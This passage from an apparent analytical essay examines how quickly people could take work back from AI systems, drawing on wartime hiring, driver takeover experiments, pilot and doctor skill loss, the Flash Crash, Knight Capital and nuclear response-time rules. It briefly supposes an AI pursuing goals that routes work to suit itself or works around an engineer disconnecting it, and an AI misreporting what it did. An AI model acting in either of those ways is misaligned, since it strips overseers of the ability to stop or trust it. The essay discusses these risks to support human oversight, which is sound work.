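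Cutting trading hours did not clear the backlog quickly. Late deliveries reached about $4 billion in December 1968, after six months of Wednesday closings, and the exchanges went back to shorter trading days in 1969. The backlog shrank as firms improved their procedures and a falling market reduced trading, but many firms failed or merged meanwhile. Eventually the industry automated too. In 1973 it set up the Depository Trust Company, which held certificates in one place and recorded most changes of ownership as bookkeeping entries, so clerks no longer had to carry the paper around.

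Still, cutting demand gave the clerks more time, because most share trades can wait until Thursday. The delay may hurt someone who needs to sell stock to pay a hospital bill, but a broker can put that sale first.

Telephone companies could have cut demand too. In a breakdown, they could have kept lines open for doctors and fire stations, limited the length of other calls and asked people to write letters. Bell's gap of 825,000 operators was therefore for full service. Emergency calls would have required far fewer operators, although those operators would still have needed working switchboards.

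The telephone's history shows that a society can accept automation it has no practical way to undo. Nobody kept hundreds of thousands of spare operators in case dial failed, and doing so would have wasted their time. But this is weak support for doing the same with AI. A mechanical switch could break or connect a wrong number, but it had no aims of its own, so it could not route calls to suit itself or work around an engineer trying to disconnect it. People needed an alternative only in case the switches broke down, and they could use other switches. With an AI system that pursues goals, they might also need an alternative so that they could refuse what the system was doing, which is why some writers treat dependence itself as a loss of control. And if the system runs hospitals or water supplies, much of its work cannot wait as a telephone call or a share trade can.

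## Wartime mobilization as a limit on how fast staff can be added

The Bell System could not have hired 825,000 operators overnight, but countries have added that many workers within a few years. During the Second World War, American aircraft makers and their suppliers took on about two million people in less than four years. The war is the best-documented case of governments adding staff as fast as they could, so it gives a rough upper limit on how quickly people could take work back from AI.

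### A whole workforce and a single industry

In 1940 the United States had 47.5 million employed civilians and about 540,000 people in the armed forces. In 1944 it had 54 million and 11.4 million, by the official annual averages. The combined total grew 36% in four years, or about 8% a year. The fall in unemployment from 14.6% to 1.2% accounts for roughly 7.5 million of the 17 million extra people. The rest came from growth in the labor force, and the country needed women for most of that growth, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Women held 32% of civilian jobs in 1943. Manufacturing employed over three million more women in March 1944 than in 1940, according to *Rise and Fall of Female Labor Force Participation During World War II* (2018).

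Britain went further and conscripted women. From early 1941 the government made them register for work, one age group at a time. In December unmarried women and childless widows aged 20 to 30 became liable for call-up and could choose between the auxiliary services, civil defense and industry. Even so, Britain's working population, including the armed forces, grew by only about 13% between 1939 and 1943. The number of women in it rose by about 40%, but the count excluded domestic servants, so some of that increase came from maids taking factory jobs.

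A single favored industry could grow much faster. The American aircraft industry grew from at most 100,000 workers in January 1940 to 2.1 million in November 1943, as Levenson (1944) reported in *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin. The Army Air Forces grew by an even larger multiple, from 22,000 people in 1939 to 2.4 million in 1944, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945).

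| Group | Start | Later | Multiple | Time taken | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All civilian workers and armed forces | 48.1 million (1940) | 65.4 million (1944) | 1.36 | 4 years | 9 years |
| Armed forces | 540,000 (1940) | 11.4 million (1944) | 21 | 4 years | 11 months |
| Army Air Forces | 22,000 (1939) | 2.4 million (1944) | 109 | 5 years | 9 months |
| Aircraft industry | 100,000 (January 1940) | 2.1 million (November 1943) | 21 | 3 years 10 months | 10.5 months |
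| Aircraft engine plants | 16,000 (January 1940) | 340,000 (February 1944) | 21 | 4 years 1 month | 11 months |

The last column shows the doubling time, calculated as the time taken divided by the base-2 logarithm of the multiple. Groups that had priority doubled about every nine to eleven months, while the whole workforce would have needed nine years to double.

The aircraft makers could grow this fast because they started small. They had about 0.2% of civilian jobs in 1940 and 4% at the peak, so they could nearly always hire from other industries. An industry that already employed 5% of a country's workers could not grow more than 20-fold even if it hired everyone else.

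If the insurer with 400 adjusters had the same priority that aircraft makers had, it would take about six years to reach 50,000, doubling its staff seven times. A large country can spare 50,000 people, so a determined government might get there sooner. But if a fault in one widely used model shut down the AI at every insurer, bank and hospital, they would all compete for the same people, and growth would be closer to 36% than to 21-fold.

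Wartime output rose partly because each worker produced more. Levenson also found that the weight of airframes produced per employee rose from 21 pounds in January 1941 to 96 pounds in May 1944. If adjusters' productivity rose by the same factor, the insurer would need about 11,000 of them instead of 50,000. A gain that large seems unlikely. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the Army Air Forces' history, says aircraft making was changing from handwork to mass production at the time. An insurer that gave up its AI would be moving back toward handwork, although its adjusters could still use ordinary software.

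### What made the surge possible

The United States began its wartime mobilization with about eight million unemployed people. It had used up most of this reserve by the end of the war, when unemployment fell as low as 1%, according to the Cato Institute. A country that had relied on AI for years might have even more unemployed people if AI had taken their jobs. They might not know how to settle insurance claims, but most of the new aircraft workers also had no experience building airplanes when they were hired.

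Managers could hire inexperienced people because they had split skilled jobs into simple ones. Levenson wrote that airframe plants, once they had overcome their reluctance to hire women, had many jobs that women could do after only "nominal training". The number of women in airframe, engine and propeller plants rose from 23,000 in January 1942 to 486,000 in November 1943. Propeller plants had fewer jobs of this kind, and women's share of their workforce never rose above 28%, compared with 40% in airframe plants. Some work done by AI would be easy to split up. One clerk could check that a claimant was insured while another looked up the price of a treatment. Deciding whether the treatment was necessary would be harder to split into simple jobs.

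In 1940 the US government set up Training Within Industry to teach supervisors how to train people quickly. In a ten-hour course, supervisors learned to break a job into steps, note what mattered in each, demonstrate the job, and watch the learner do it. By 1945 the program had certified about 1.75 million people in more than 16,000 plants. One of its first problems was a shortage of lens grinders, whose trade took years to learn. The program's staff found that grinders spent much of the day on tasks that did not need an expert, and gave those tasks to newcomers, who could learn them in months.

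This method requires someone who already knows the job. Suppose each of the insurer's 400 adjusters could train five people in two months, and each trainee could then do the same. The insurer would have 2,400 adjusters after the first round, 14,400 after the second and 86,400 after the third, so six months of training would be enough. It would need ten months if it started with only ten adjusters, and it couldn't use this method at all if it had none. Real training would be slower, since a person with two months' experience is unlikely to be a good teacher, and the insurer would also have to find the recruits. Even so, keeping a few people who are very good at the work seems to be worth much more than their own output.

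The aircraft makers also borrowed experts from related industries. At the start of 1940, two companies employed nearly 90% of the workers in aircraft engine plants. By the wartime peak, half of all engine workers were in plants run by car companies such as Ford and Buick, which knew how to mass-produce engines. After years of AI operation, related industries might also have lost the skills to do the work without AI. The AI could help fill this gap if people prepared early enough. It could explain its methods, and its records would give learners millions of worked examples. But people who switched it off because they no longer trusted it would need experts to check that material first.

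Compulsion also helped the US mobilize. The government drafted men into the armed forces and required manufacturers to convert their factories to war production. It never conscripted civilians for factory work, relying mostly on good wages and patriotism instead. A government facing a national emergency might take such powers again, but a company whose AI had failed could only offer workers more money.

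The wartime workforce also broke up quickly. The armed forces discharged 13 million people after the war, and women's participation in the labor force was almost back to its prewar level by the spring of 1946. A country that trained a reserve of people to replace its AI would probably have to keep paying them to stay available.

### 45 times the code

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, published in October 2026, gives a current ratio to compare with the wartime figures. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026). The average amount of code each engineer contributed per day was more than 45 times the 2024 level. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026), which covers an amended version of the filing, explains that this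 compares the three months to September 30, 2026 with the whole of 2024.

To produce that much code at the 2024 rate, Anthropic would need 44 more engineers for each one it has. At the aircraft industry's pace, hiring them would take almost five years. One company might hire faster by outbidding other employers, but a whole industry could not. The United States has about 1.7 million software developers. If all of them had increased their output 45-fold, matching that output at the old rate would take about 76 million people, or almost half of the country's workers. Doing the work without any AI might take even more people, because Anthropic's engineers could already use Claude in 2024.

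But the 45-fold figure measures the amount of code, which is a poor guide to the value of the work. Montoro pointed out that the filing does not define a "contribution" or state how much of the code went into use without human changes.

### Twenty soldiers and two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has an even larger ratio. It uses the Maven Smart System, software that applies AI to satellite and drone images, highlights possible targets, and sends strike requests up the chain of command. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, a cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Many people regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in US military history.

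Probasco based the study on interviews with people involved in developing the system and on observation of one exercise in June 2023. The study focused on how the Army developed the software, so it did not examine the details of targeting. An exercise is also easier than a war. The 100-to-1 ratio is therefore only a rough guide to how much labor the system saves.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, still uses the comparison as the most striking public measure of the system's productivity gains and adds that performance has since improved dramatically. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a formal, long-term acquisition program.

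At the aircraft industry's pace, a cell of 20 would take almost six years to grow to 2,000. The Army could transfer 2,000 of its hundreds of thousands of other soldiers within weeks, but it would have trouble finding enough who could do the job. It might also need fewer than 2,000. Drew Cukor, the first head of the project that produced Maven, said that before such technology people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. Much of the time saved may therefore come from bringing the data into one place, which ordinary software could keep doing if the Army switched off the AI.

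### How much of the work people would have to replace

An objection to all these ratios is that much of an AI system's work, like the 800 software fixes Claude shipped in April, could be left undone. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how far this is true of software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who had adopted AI coding tools with similar developers from a year earlier, to avoid including undetected AI users in the comparison group.

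The gains became smaller at each step toward a finished product. With the full set of AI tools, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many commits (bundles of related changes) and 2.5 times as many requests to merge changes into a project, but only 1.3 times as many releases (the packaged versions that go out to users). App stores show a similar gap. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not increase.

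Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the parts of the job that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, the two have to go together in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers, so 0.25 means that extra code is of little use without extra human effort. The model is highly simplified, but the measured drop from code to releases does not depend on it.

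Suppose 100 developers release 13 versions of their software a year with AI and would release 10 without it. To keep releasing 13 without AI, the company would need 130 developers, or 30 more than it has. To match the AI's output of code, it would need 1,730. The first figure is a much better estimate of the staff needed, and most companies could probably fill a gap of that proportion within a year.

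The gap grows if the company cuts its staff. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article from MIT's business school, calls smaller teams an obvious first step for companies that use these tools. With 77 developers, this company could still release 10 versions a year using AI, but only 7 or 8 if the AI stopped.

The figure of 130 may be too low. If developers had been adding code 17 times as fast for several years, people would have to maintain all of it by hand, including parts that no person had ever read. The study also leaves out internal and business software, which includes most of what runs a bank or an AI company. The gap between code and releases may also narrow as AI takes over more of the later steps. Even so, the 45-fold increase at Anthropic probably represents a much smaller increase in useful results. METR's estimate that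 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier is more consistent with that.

In the military case, too, much of the extra output is optional. Before Maven, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts, more than any army would recruit for the job. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war in Iran, ten times as many as it could have hit before. Without Maven it could have struck fewer, and whether that would have been a loss depends on what the targets were.

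The objection is much weaker for the insurer, whose million claims a day come from customers waiting for an answer. Most of the work at hospitals and payment companies also comes from outside. They may be able to postpone or refuse some of it, but they can't dismiss it as work the AI created.

### Emergencies and planned withdrawals

The wartime figures are far too optimistic for an emergency that lasts days. Airframe plants grew fastest in June 1940, when they added 11% to their workforce. At that rate the insurer would have 444 adjusters after a month, and they could settle fewer than 9,000 of the million claims arriving each day. The largest monthly intake was 49,500 people in December 1942, nearly three years into the expansion and after the number of airframe producers had risen from 21 to 54. An organization whose AI suddenly stops has only the people it has already trained. If they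 worked twelve hours a day instead of eight, it would have 50% more labor for as long as they could keep that up.

The wartime figures may be too pessimistic for a withdrawal planned over many years. An organization that doubled its staff every 10.5 months for ten years would grow more than 2,000-fold, so its main limits would be the country's population and the time needed to learn jobs such as medicine, rather than the rate of growth. It could also keep the AI running while people learned, hand work over to them one kind at a time, and decide which work was worth keeping. The aircraft makers could not plan this way because they needed the planes immediately.

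Even organizations that have time to plan may not return the work to people. The Pentagon's text-based AI tools in Maven ran on Claude until a dispute with Anthropic in 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. Officials responded by making agreements with other AI companies and promising never to depend on a single model again.

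## Experiments on how quickly people can resume control

Hiring and training people to replace a machine takes months or years. Someone who already knows the job and is sitting at the controls can take over within seconds, but usually needs longer to do the job well. Researchers have measured how long people need to take over and how long they need to perform well, mostly with drivers in simulated self-driving cars, where every driver can face the same accident without being hurt.

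### Acting before understanding

Takeover time is the time between a request to resume control and a person's first effective action, such as braking or turning the wheel. The measurement ends there even if the driver does not understand what is happening.

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what a system is doing and what will happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. A driver who looks up from a tablet perceives a car ahead, comprehends that it has crashed and is blocking her lane, and projects that she will hit it in four seconds unless she moves over. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, list two difficulties for people who are "out of the loop" because a machine has been doing their work. They may not notice that the machine has failed, and may struggle to understand the state it left things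 in.

People can act without all three levels. A warning tone, for example, is enough to make a driver brake. Such quick reactions sometimes save people, but even an almost instant response can come too late. On January 9, 1997, ice built up on the wings of Comair Flight 3272 as it approached Detroit. The plane began a gentle left turn and then banked more and more steeply, while the autopilot turned the control wheel to the right to correct it. The autopilot could not command a bank of more than 25 degrees, but no alarm sounded when the plane passed that angle. At 45 degrees the autopilot disconnected. According to Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017), the pilots turned the wheel against the roll within a second, but in less than two seconds the plane had rolled to 140 degrees. All 29 people aboard died.

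### Drivers taking back the wheel

In *“Take over!”* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested 32 BMW employees in a simulated car that drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane freeway. The researchers told them the system was flawless and gave them a distracting visual task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved aside to reveal an accident, and a tone and an icon signaled the driver to take over. Half the drivers had five seconds before they would reach the accident, and half had seven. Another group drove the same road by hand and got no warning.

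Drivers with the five-second warning first braked after an average of 2.06 seconds, compared with 3.10 seconds for those with the seven-second warning. The drivers with the shorter warning generally reacted worse, and three of them stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a few drivers looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so the others could have hit a car in their blind spot.

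The manual drivers reacted in about half the time taken by drivers who had been using the automation, and much more smoothly. With five seconds to go, the automation users braked or swerved with 2.4 times the peak acceleration of the manual drivers. With seven seconds the ratio was 3.2, so two more seconds did not make up for not having been in control. The exact ratios are uncertain because, after exclusions, the researchers had only 28 automated drives and 13 manual ones to compare.

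Drivers take much longer to steer steadily again. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues put experienced drivers on a simulated motorway at 70 mph in a car that controlled its own speed and steering. On one drive the automation switched off every six minutes. On another it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. The 37 drivers in the analysis took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily. A car at 70 mph covers more than a kilometer in that time. Drivers did better when the automation switched off on schedule, probably because they were expecting it. They got no advance request to take over, which may explain why their first response was so much slower than in Gold's experiment.

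Most of these experiments used emergencies, in which people hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to take over in ordinary simulated traffic, and only when they felt safe. Eriksson's thesis reports a median takeover time of 4.57 seconds when drivers had nothing else to do and 6.06 seconds when they had been reading *National Geographic*. Times ranged from about 2 seconds to almost 26. Some of the slow drivers may have been in no hurry, but a car that allowed everyone only the median time would leave half of these takeovers unfinished. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) advised designers to plan for the whole range of times as well as the average.

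*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides the broadest evidence, combining 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition tested. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it is weak evidence of how fast they could have been.

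Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which gives a better idea of what causes a delay. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average, and closing their eyes added 1.19 seconds. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over. Age had no consistent effect. Times also varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was slower (a correlation of 0.82), so anything that delays the typical person is likely to delay the slowest people even more.

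Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. In test-track experiments, Pipkorn (2020) found that drivers took over safely, and drove about as well as after a long stretch of manual driving, if the car prompted them before the hazard came into view. This held for automated drives of up to 15 minutes. A person who has supervised an AI system for a year might do much worse, or might know how the system behaves well enough to do better.

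### More automation, worse recovery

Automation also slows people's decisions in tasks that don't involve steering a vehicle. In an early laboratory experiment, people did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human experts. When the program failed, people with poor situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. This was most likely because they had been passively reading the program's answers instead of working things out themselves. People who kept more control over the task lost less situation awareness.

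Later researchers compared degrees of automation to see whether less automation does less damage. Across 18 such experiments, performance tended to be better with more automation while the machine worked, and worse after it failed. The average rank correlation between automation and performance, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for manual work after a failure. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29). Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree is, the farther it falls.

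The figure for failures is less certain than the one for routine work, because only nine of the experiments reported it and some of those found no loss. The harm seemed most likely when a machine went from analyzing information to choosing what to do about it. A hospital program that flags abnormal symptoms and suggests a diagnosis still leaves the doctor to choose the treatment. If the program chooses the treatment too, the doctor has much less reason to think the case through. An operation run by AI is automated well beyond that level.

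### Skills after months or years of AI help

Someone who does worse when the AI is off has not necessarily lost any skill. An accountant is slower without a spreadsheet, even if using one has not harmed her arithmetic. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) distinguishes the loss of a useful tool from a change in the person who used it. Heydari adds that a test without AI measures what people can do now, but not what they could have done if they had never used it. Showing skill loss therefore requires comparing people with their own earlier performance or with similar people who worked without AI.

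Airline pilots have relied on automation for longer than most professions. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reports that they may fly by hand for only 5 to 15 minutes of a flight. The psychologists Casner and Schooler tested airline pilots and found that they could still handle the aircraft well but had lost some of the thinking skills that manual flying requires. Park and colleagues put the share who failed basic situation-awareness tasks at 38%.

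This suggests that an organization could easily test the wrong skill. A pilot who holds a steady course in a simulator may still lose track of where the plane is. But the pilots were not randomly assigned to careers with or without autopilots, so other differences might explain some of the failures. Park and colleagues also treat the 38% as a 38% drop in pilots' average ability. That doesn't follow, since a small decline could push many people just below a pass mark.

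In medicine, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. After about 12 weeks of working with AI, the doctors' detection rate without it was 21% lower than before. If they had been finding adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28 of every 100 patients, they would now find them in 22. Such a quick decline is worrying in doctors with so much experience. However, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues note that the study is observational. The doctors may have been busier in the later period or seen different patients, so AI may not account for the whole drop.

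Experiments with control groups give better evidence about causes, but most involve people who are still learning. In the classroom experiment that Heydari described, students who had used ordinary GPT-4 for four 90-minute sessions scored 17% lower than the control group on an exam without it. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found that this result is statistically fragile. The students may also never have learned the mathematics, rather than losing a skill they already had.

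In a 2025 experiment, medical trainees who had received advice from a biased AI system went on to make the same kind of error without it, although they were slightly more accurate on some other cases. If the insurer's adjusters had learned to read medical bills from an AI that misread them, they might still pay bills incorrectly after it was switched off.

Practicing with AI can also help. In another 2025 study, people who had practiced writing with AI wrote better afterward without it. The effect seems to depend on whether the AI does the work for people or helps them learn to do it.

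Managers could miss a loss of skill if they measured only how much AI improves their staff's work. Heydari gives an example in which people's scores fall from 90 to 85 with AI and from 80 to 70 without it. The apparent benefit of AI rises from 10 points to 15, even though both scores have fallen.

### A team that inherits thousands of decisions

Unlike a driver, who takes back one familiar task and can see most of what she needs through the windshield, a team taking over from an AI system may have to reconstruct thousands of decisions and the reasons for them before it can safely make the next one.

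Suppose the insurer's AI also negotiates prices with hospitals, and managers stop it with 6,000 negotiations under way. An employee could answer the next email from a hospital within a minute, which would count as a short takeover time. But to answer it well, she would have to find out what the AI had offered, what the hospital had conceded, and whether the offer depended on a deal with someone else. If each negotiation took 20 minutes to reconstruct, all 6,000 would take 2,000 hours, or five working days for 50 people.

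That estimate is an extrapolation, and the 20 minutes is a guess. Driving experiments cannot supply a better number, because a driver can infer most of what she needs to know about the last few minutes from the car's position and speed. The drivers had also driven for years, while some of the insurer's staff might never have negotiated a price. Like the drivers, though, the staff would probably start acting before they could act well. A drill that measured only the time until the first email would therefore make the team look ready almost a week too early.

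A team does have some advantages over a driver. Its members can divide the work and put off most of it. If only 300 hospitals need an answer that day, 50 people could catch up on those negotiations in two hours. The team can also read the AI's records, though these will be less useful if they list offers without reasons, or if managers stopped the AI because they suspected it was misreporting what it did.

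### What longer warnings and practice can fix

Longer warnings help people who know the work but need time to see what is happening. They can also prevent the rushed braking and missed blind-spot checks that Gold and colleagues saw. The gains eventually level off, because extra time does not make anyone a better driver. With a week's notice, the insurer's staff could read the files before the AI stopped. But a system can only give notice of a failure it can predict. A self-driving car traveling at 120 km/h must detect an obstacle 233 meters away to give seven seconds' warning. An AI that does not detect that it is misreading bills cannot warn anyone about it.

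Periodic manual practice addresses skill loss. The one-second improvement on drivers' second takeover shows that even a single rehearsal can make people faster, at least within the same experiment. How much practice would preserve a skill over years is much less clear. Park and colleagues propose having people do 20% of tasks without AI, based on a simulation in which this preserved 92% more skill than the baseline. They model skill, *H*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

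*dH/dt* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

Here *D* is the share of work that people hand to the AI, *α* is how fast they learn by doing the rest, and *β* is how fast they forget. The small constant *ε* lets a complete beginner learn something. If *D* stays fixed and *ε* is small enough to ignore, skill settles at:

*H* = 1 − (*β*/*α*) × *D*/(1 − *D*)

With 20% practice, *D* is 0.8 and *H* is 1 − 4*β*/*α*. People who learn ten times as fast as they forget would keep 60% of full skill. If they learn only four times as fast, their skill would fall almost to zero in the model. So 20% practice could be enough for some jobs but not others. Park and colleagues estimated each profession's forgetting rate from a single observed decline, and nobody has tested the 20% rule on a real workforce.

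The pilots' results suggest that practice needs to include navigating and diagnosing faults without help, as well as handling the controls. The insurer's adjusters would likewise need to practice settling difficult claims from scratch and checking their answers against something other than the AI's.

Intermediate automation keeps people involved by leaving them part of the task. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested different ways of dividing a changing control task between a person and a computer. It proposed intermediate levels to preserve situation awareness and reduce trouble when the automation fails. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* acknowledges that other experiments have given mixed results. This approach also gives up some of the benefit of automating. If the insurer required a person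 to choose the outcome of each claim while the AI gathered the evidence, its staff would stay in practice, but 400 people could not make a million choices a day.

Better displays shorten the time people need to notice and understand a problem. An alarm at 25 degrees of bank would have given the Comair pilots a chance to act before the autopilot disengaged. In a driving experiment cited in Eriksson's thesis, drivers responded to a failure 1.1 seconds sooner if they could see how reliable the automation was. Zhang and colleagues found that a sound or vibration cut takeover time by about 1.4 seconds compared with a visual warning alone, though only a few studies tested this. For the insurer's negotiators, a good display would be a short summary of each deal with the reasons for the last offer. Cutting the catch-up time for each deal from 20 minutes to 5 would reduce each person's total from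 five days to ten hours of work, but it would not help someone who had never learned to negotiate.

All these remedies work only if a person has at least a second or two to act. Of the 520 average times to take back control that Zhang and colleagues collected, the fastest was 0.69 seconds, more than three times as long as the insurer's card system has for each purchase. People who only had to brake at a bright red stop sign averaged 0.87 seconds. Practice and a clearer display might speed up a clerk's decision, but not by nearly enough. A longer warning would help only if the system could predict its mistake before the customer reached the till.

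## Work that happens too fast for people

The insurer's card system is an invented example of machine tempo, but investigators have timed several real accidents in which people could not keep up. Such accidents can be measured with two clocks. The damage clock runs from the first sign of trouble until the serious harm is complete, and the restoration clock runs from the loss of a service until it is back. People can prevent harm only if they notice the problem, decide what to do and act before the damage clock runs out, but they may still have plenty of time to lead the restoration.

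Some damage builds up over time, so the loss is roughly the rate of damage multiplied by the time people take to stop it. If a faulty card system approves $50,000 of fraud a minute and a manager needs 20 minutes to switch it off, the insurer loses $1 million. A manager who switched it off in 10 minutes would halve the loss. Other damage happens all at once, as when an aircraft hits the ground, and a response that comes one second too late prevents none of it.

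### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint staff report that September. It traced the fall to the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and traded them back and forth. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about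 200 to their combined holdings. By then the E-Mini had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange that lists the E-Mini paused trading in it for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credited the pause with giving traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. A person can press a button in five seconds but can hardly work out why a market is falling, so computers probably placed most of the new orders. People had decided in advance what would trigger the pause and how long it would last.

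Researchers still disagree about what caused the crash, and nobody can test what would have happened without the pause. But the pause very likely helped, because the E-Mini's price began to recover so soon after it.

A similar measure failed in individual stocks because it applied to only one exchange. The New York Stock Exchange slowed its own trading in companies such as Accenture and Procter & Gamble, but orders went to other venues and the prices kept falling, according to CME Group. Accenture sold for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after trading in the E-Mini resumed.

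Traders also tried to take work back from their machines. Many firms' programs had paused automatically when prices moved too far, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. According to the regulators' report, some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold and they could follow only some of their usual stocks. These traders were experts working at their own desks, but many stocks still had hardly any buyers.

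By the time the market had calmed down, it was far too late for people to prevent the damage, but they could still repair some of it. After the market closed, officials agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, that had been made at prices at least 60% away from those just before the collapse. They could do this because a share trade is a record that both sides can reverse.

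### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to an installation of new software on eight servers that sent customers' orders to the market. A technician missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function, unused since 2003, which was activated by the same on-off flag the new software used. The old function was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer had received all the requested shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter it relied on and had not retested the function.

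When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on August 1, 2012, the eighth server began sending orders nonstop. It turned 212 customer orders into four million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Staff had several chances to intervene. From 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent 97 emails that named the old function, but these were not set up as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building in one account. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, lagged when trading was heavy and could not stop orders. Technicians then looked for the fault while the servers stayed connected to the market. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function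 on those as well.

Knight's staff had enough time to disconnect the system, but they used it to diagnose the problem, which was far too slow when the system was losing about $10 million a minute. If the losses built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when its technicians should disconnect a malfunctioning system. With a system this fast, it is usually better to disconnect first and look for the cause afterward.

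An automatic limit would have done much better. The account where the shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit could have stopped the orders almost at once. A limit that low might also have interrupted normal business, so Knight would have had to choose a sensible figure. But the technology was familiar, since one of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they lost too much.

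Knight survived as an independent company for only eleven more months before it merged with a competitor.

### Half an hour at a nuclear plant

Nuclear regulators deal with this problem before a plant is built. In many countries, safety must not depend on anything operators do in about the first 30 minutes after a fault. The safety principles of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) call for safety systems to start automatically when a fault develops faster than that. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors, explains this rule and quotes similar ones from international bodies. Western European regulators want designers to justify any operator action they rely on in the first 30 minutes. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide on safety analysis, SSG-2, gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere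 in the plant.

The clock starts when an alarm tells the operators that a safety system is needed. The requirement amounts to this:

*the longer of 30 minutes and the diagnosis time + time to carry out the action < time available*

Even if operators could diagnose a cooling fault in 12 minutes and open a valve in 5, the designer has to assume that they start opening it at minute 30. The plant must therefore be able to protect itself for more than 35 minutes. If the diagnosis takes 40 minutes, the plant must be able to protect itself for more than 45.

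ONR says the 30-minute rule rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are stressed, facing many alarms and not yet fully aware of the situation. The figure does not come from measurements of how long operators need. Operators may start a safety system early if they see the need, but they should not be able to turn off one that is responding correctly. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling within minutes, and part of the core melted.

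The rule allows for shorter reaction times in simpler jobs. A crane driver who hears an alarm can be expected to react in less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already controlling the load and the right response is always to stop.

The United States considered a similar requirement in 1978 but never adopted one. *Item B-17*, a record kept by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), assumed that trained operators would fail about once in every 100 attempts during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. These figures were highly uncertain assumptions for a cost estimate, so they are weak evidence that machines are a hundred times more reliable. The NRC closed the matter in 2000 without new requirements because plants had improved their training, simulators and emergency procedures. A current US standard, the American Nuclear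 Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), sets out how to calculate and validate the time such actions need.

Both approaches require the designer to compare the time people need with the time they will have. A hospital should make the same comparison before it hands its work to an AI.

### Ten seconds to veto a missile

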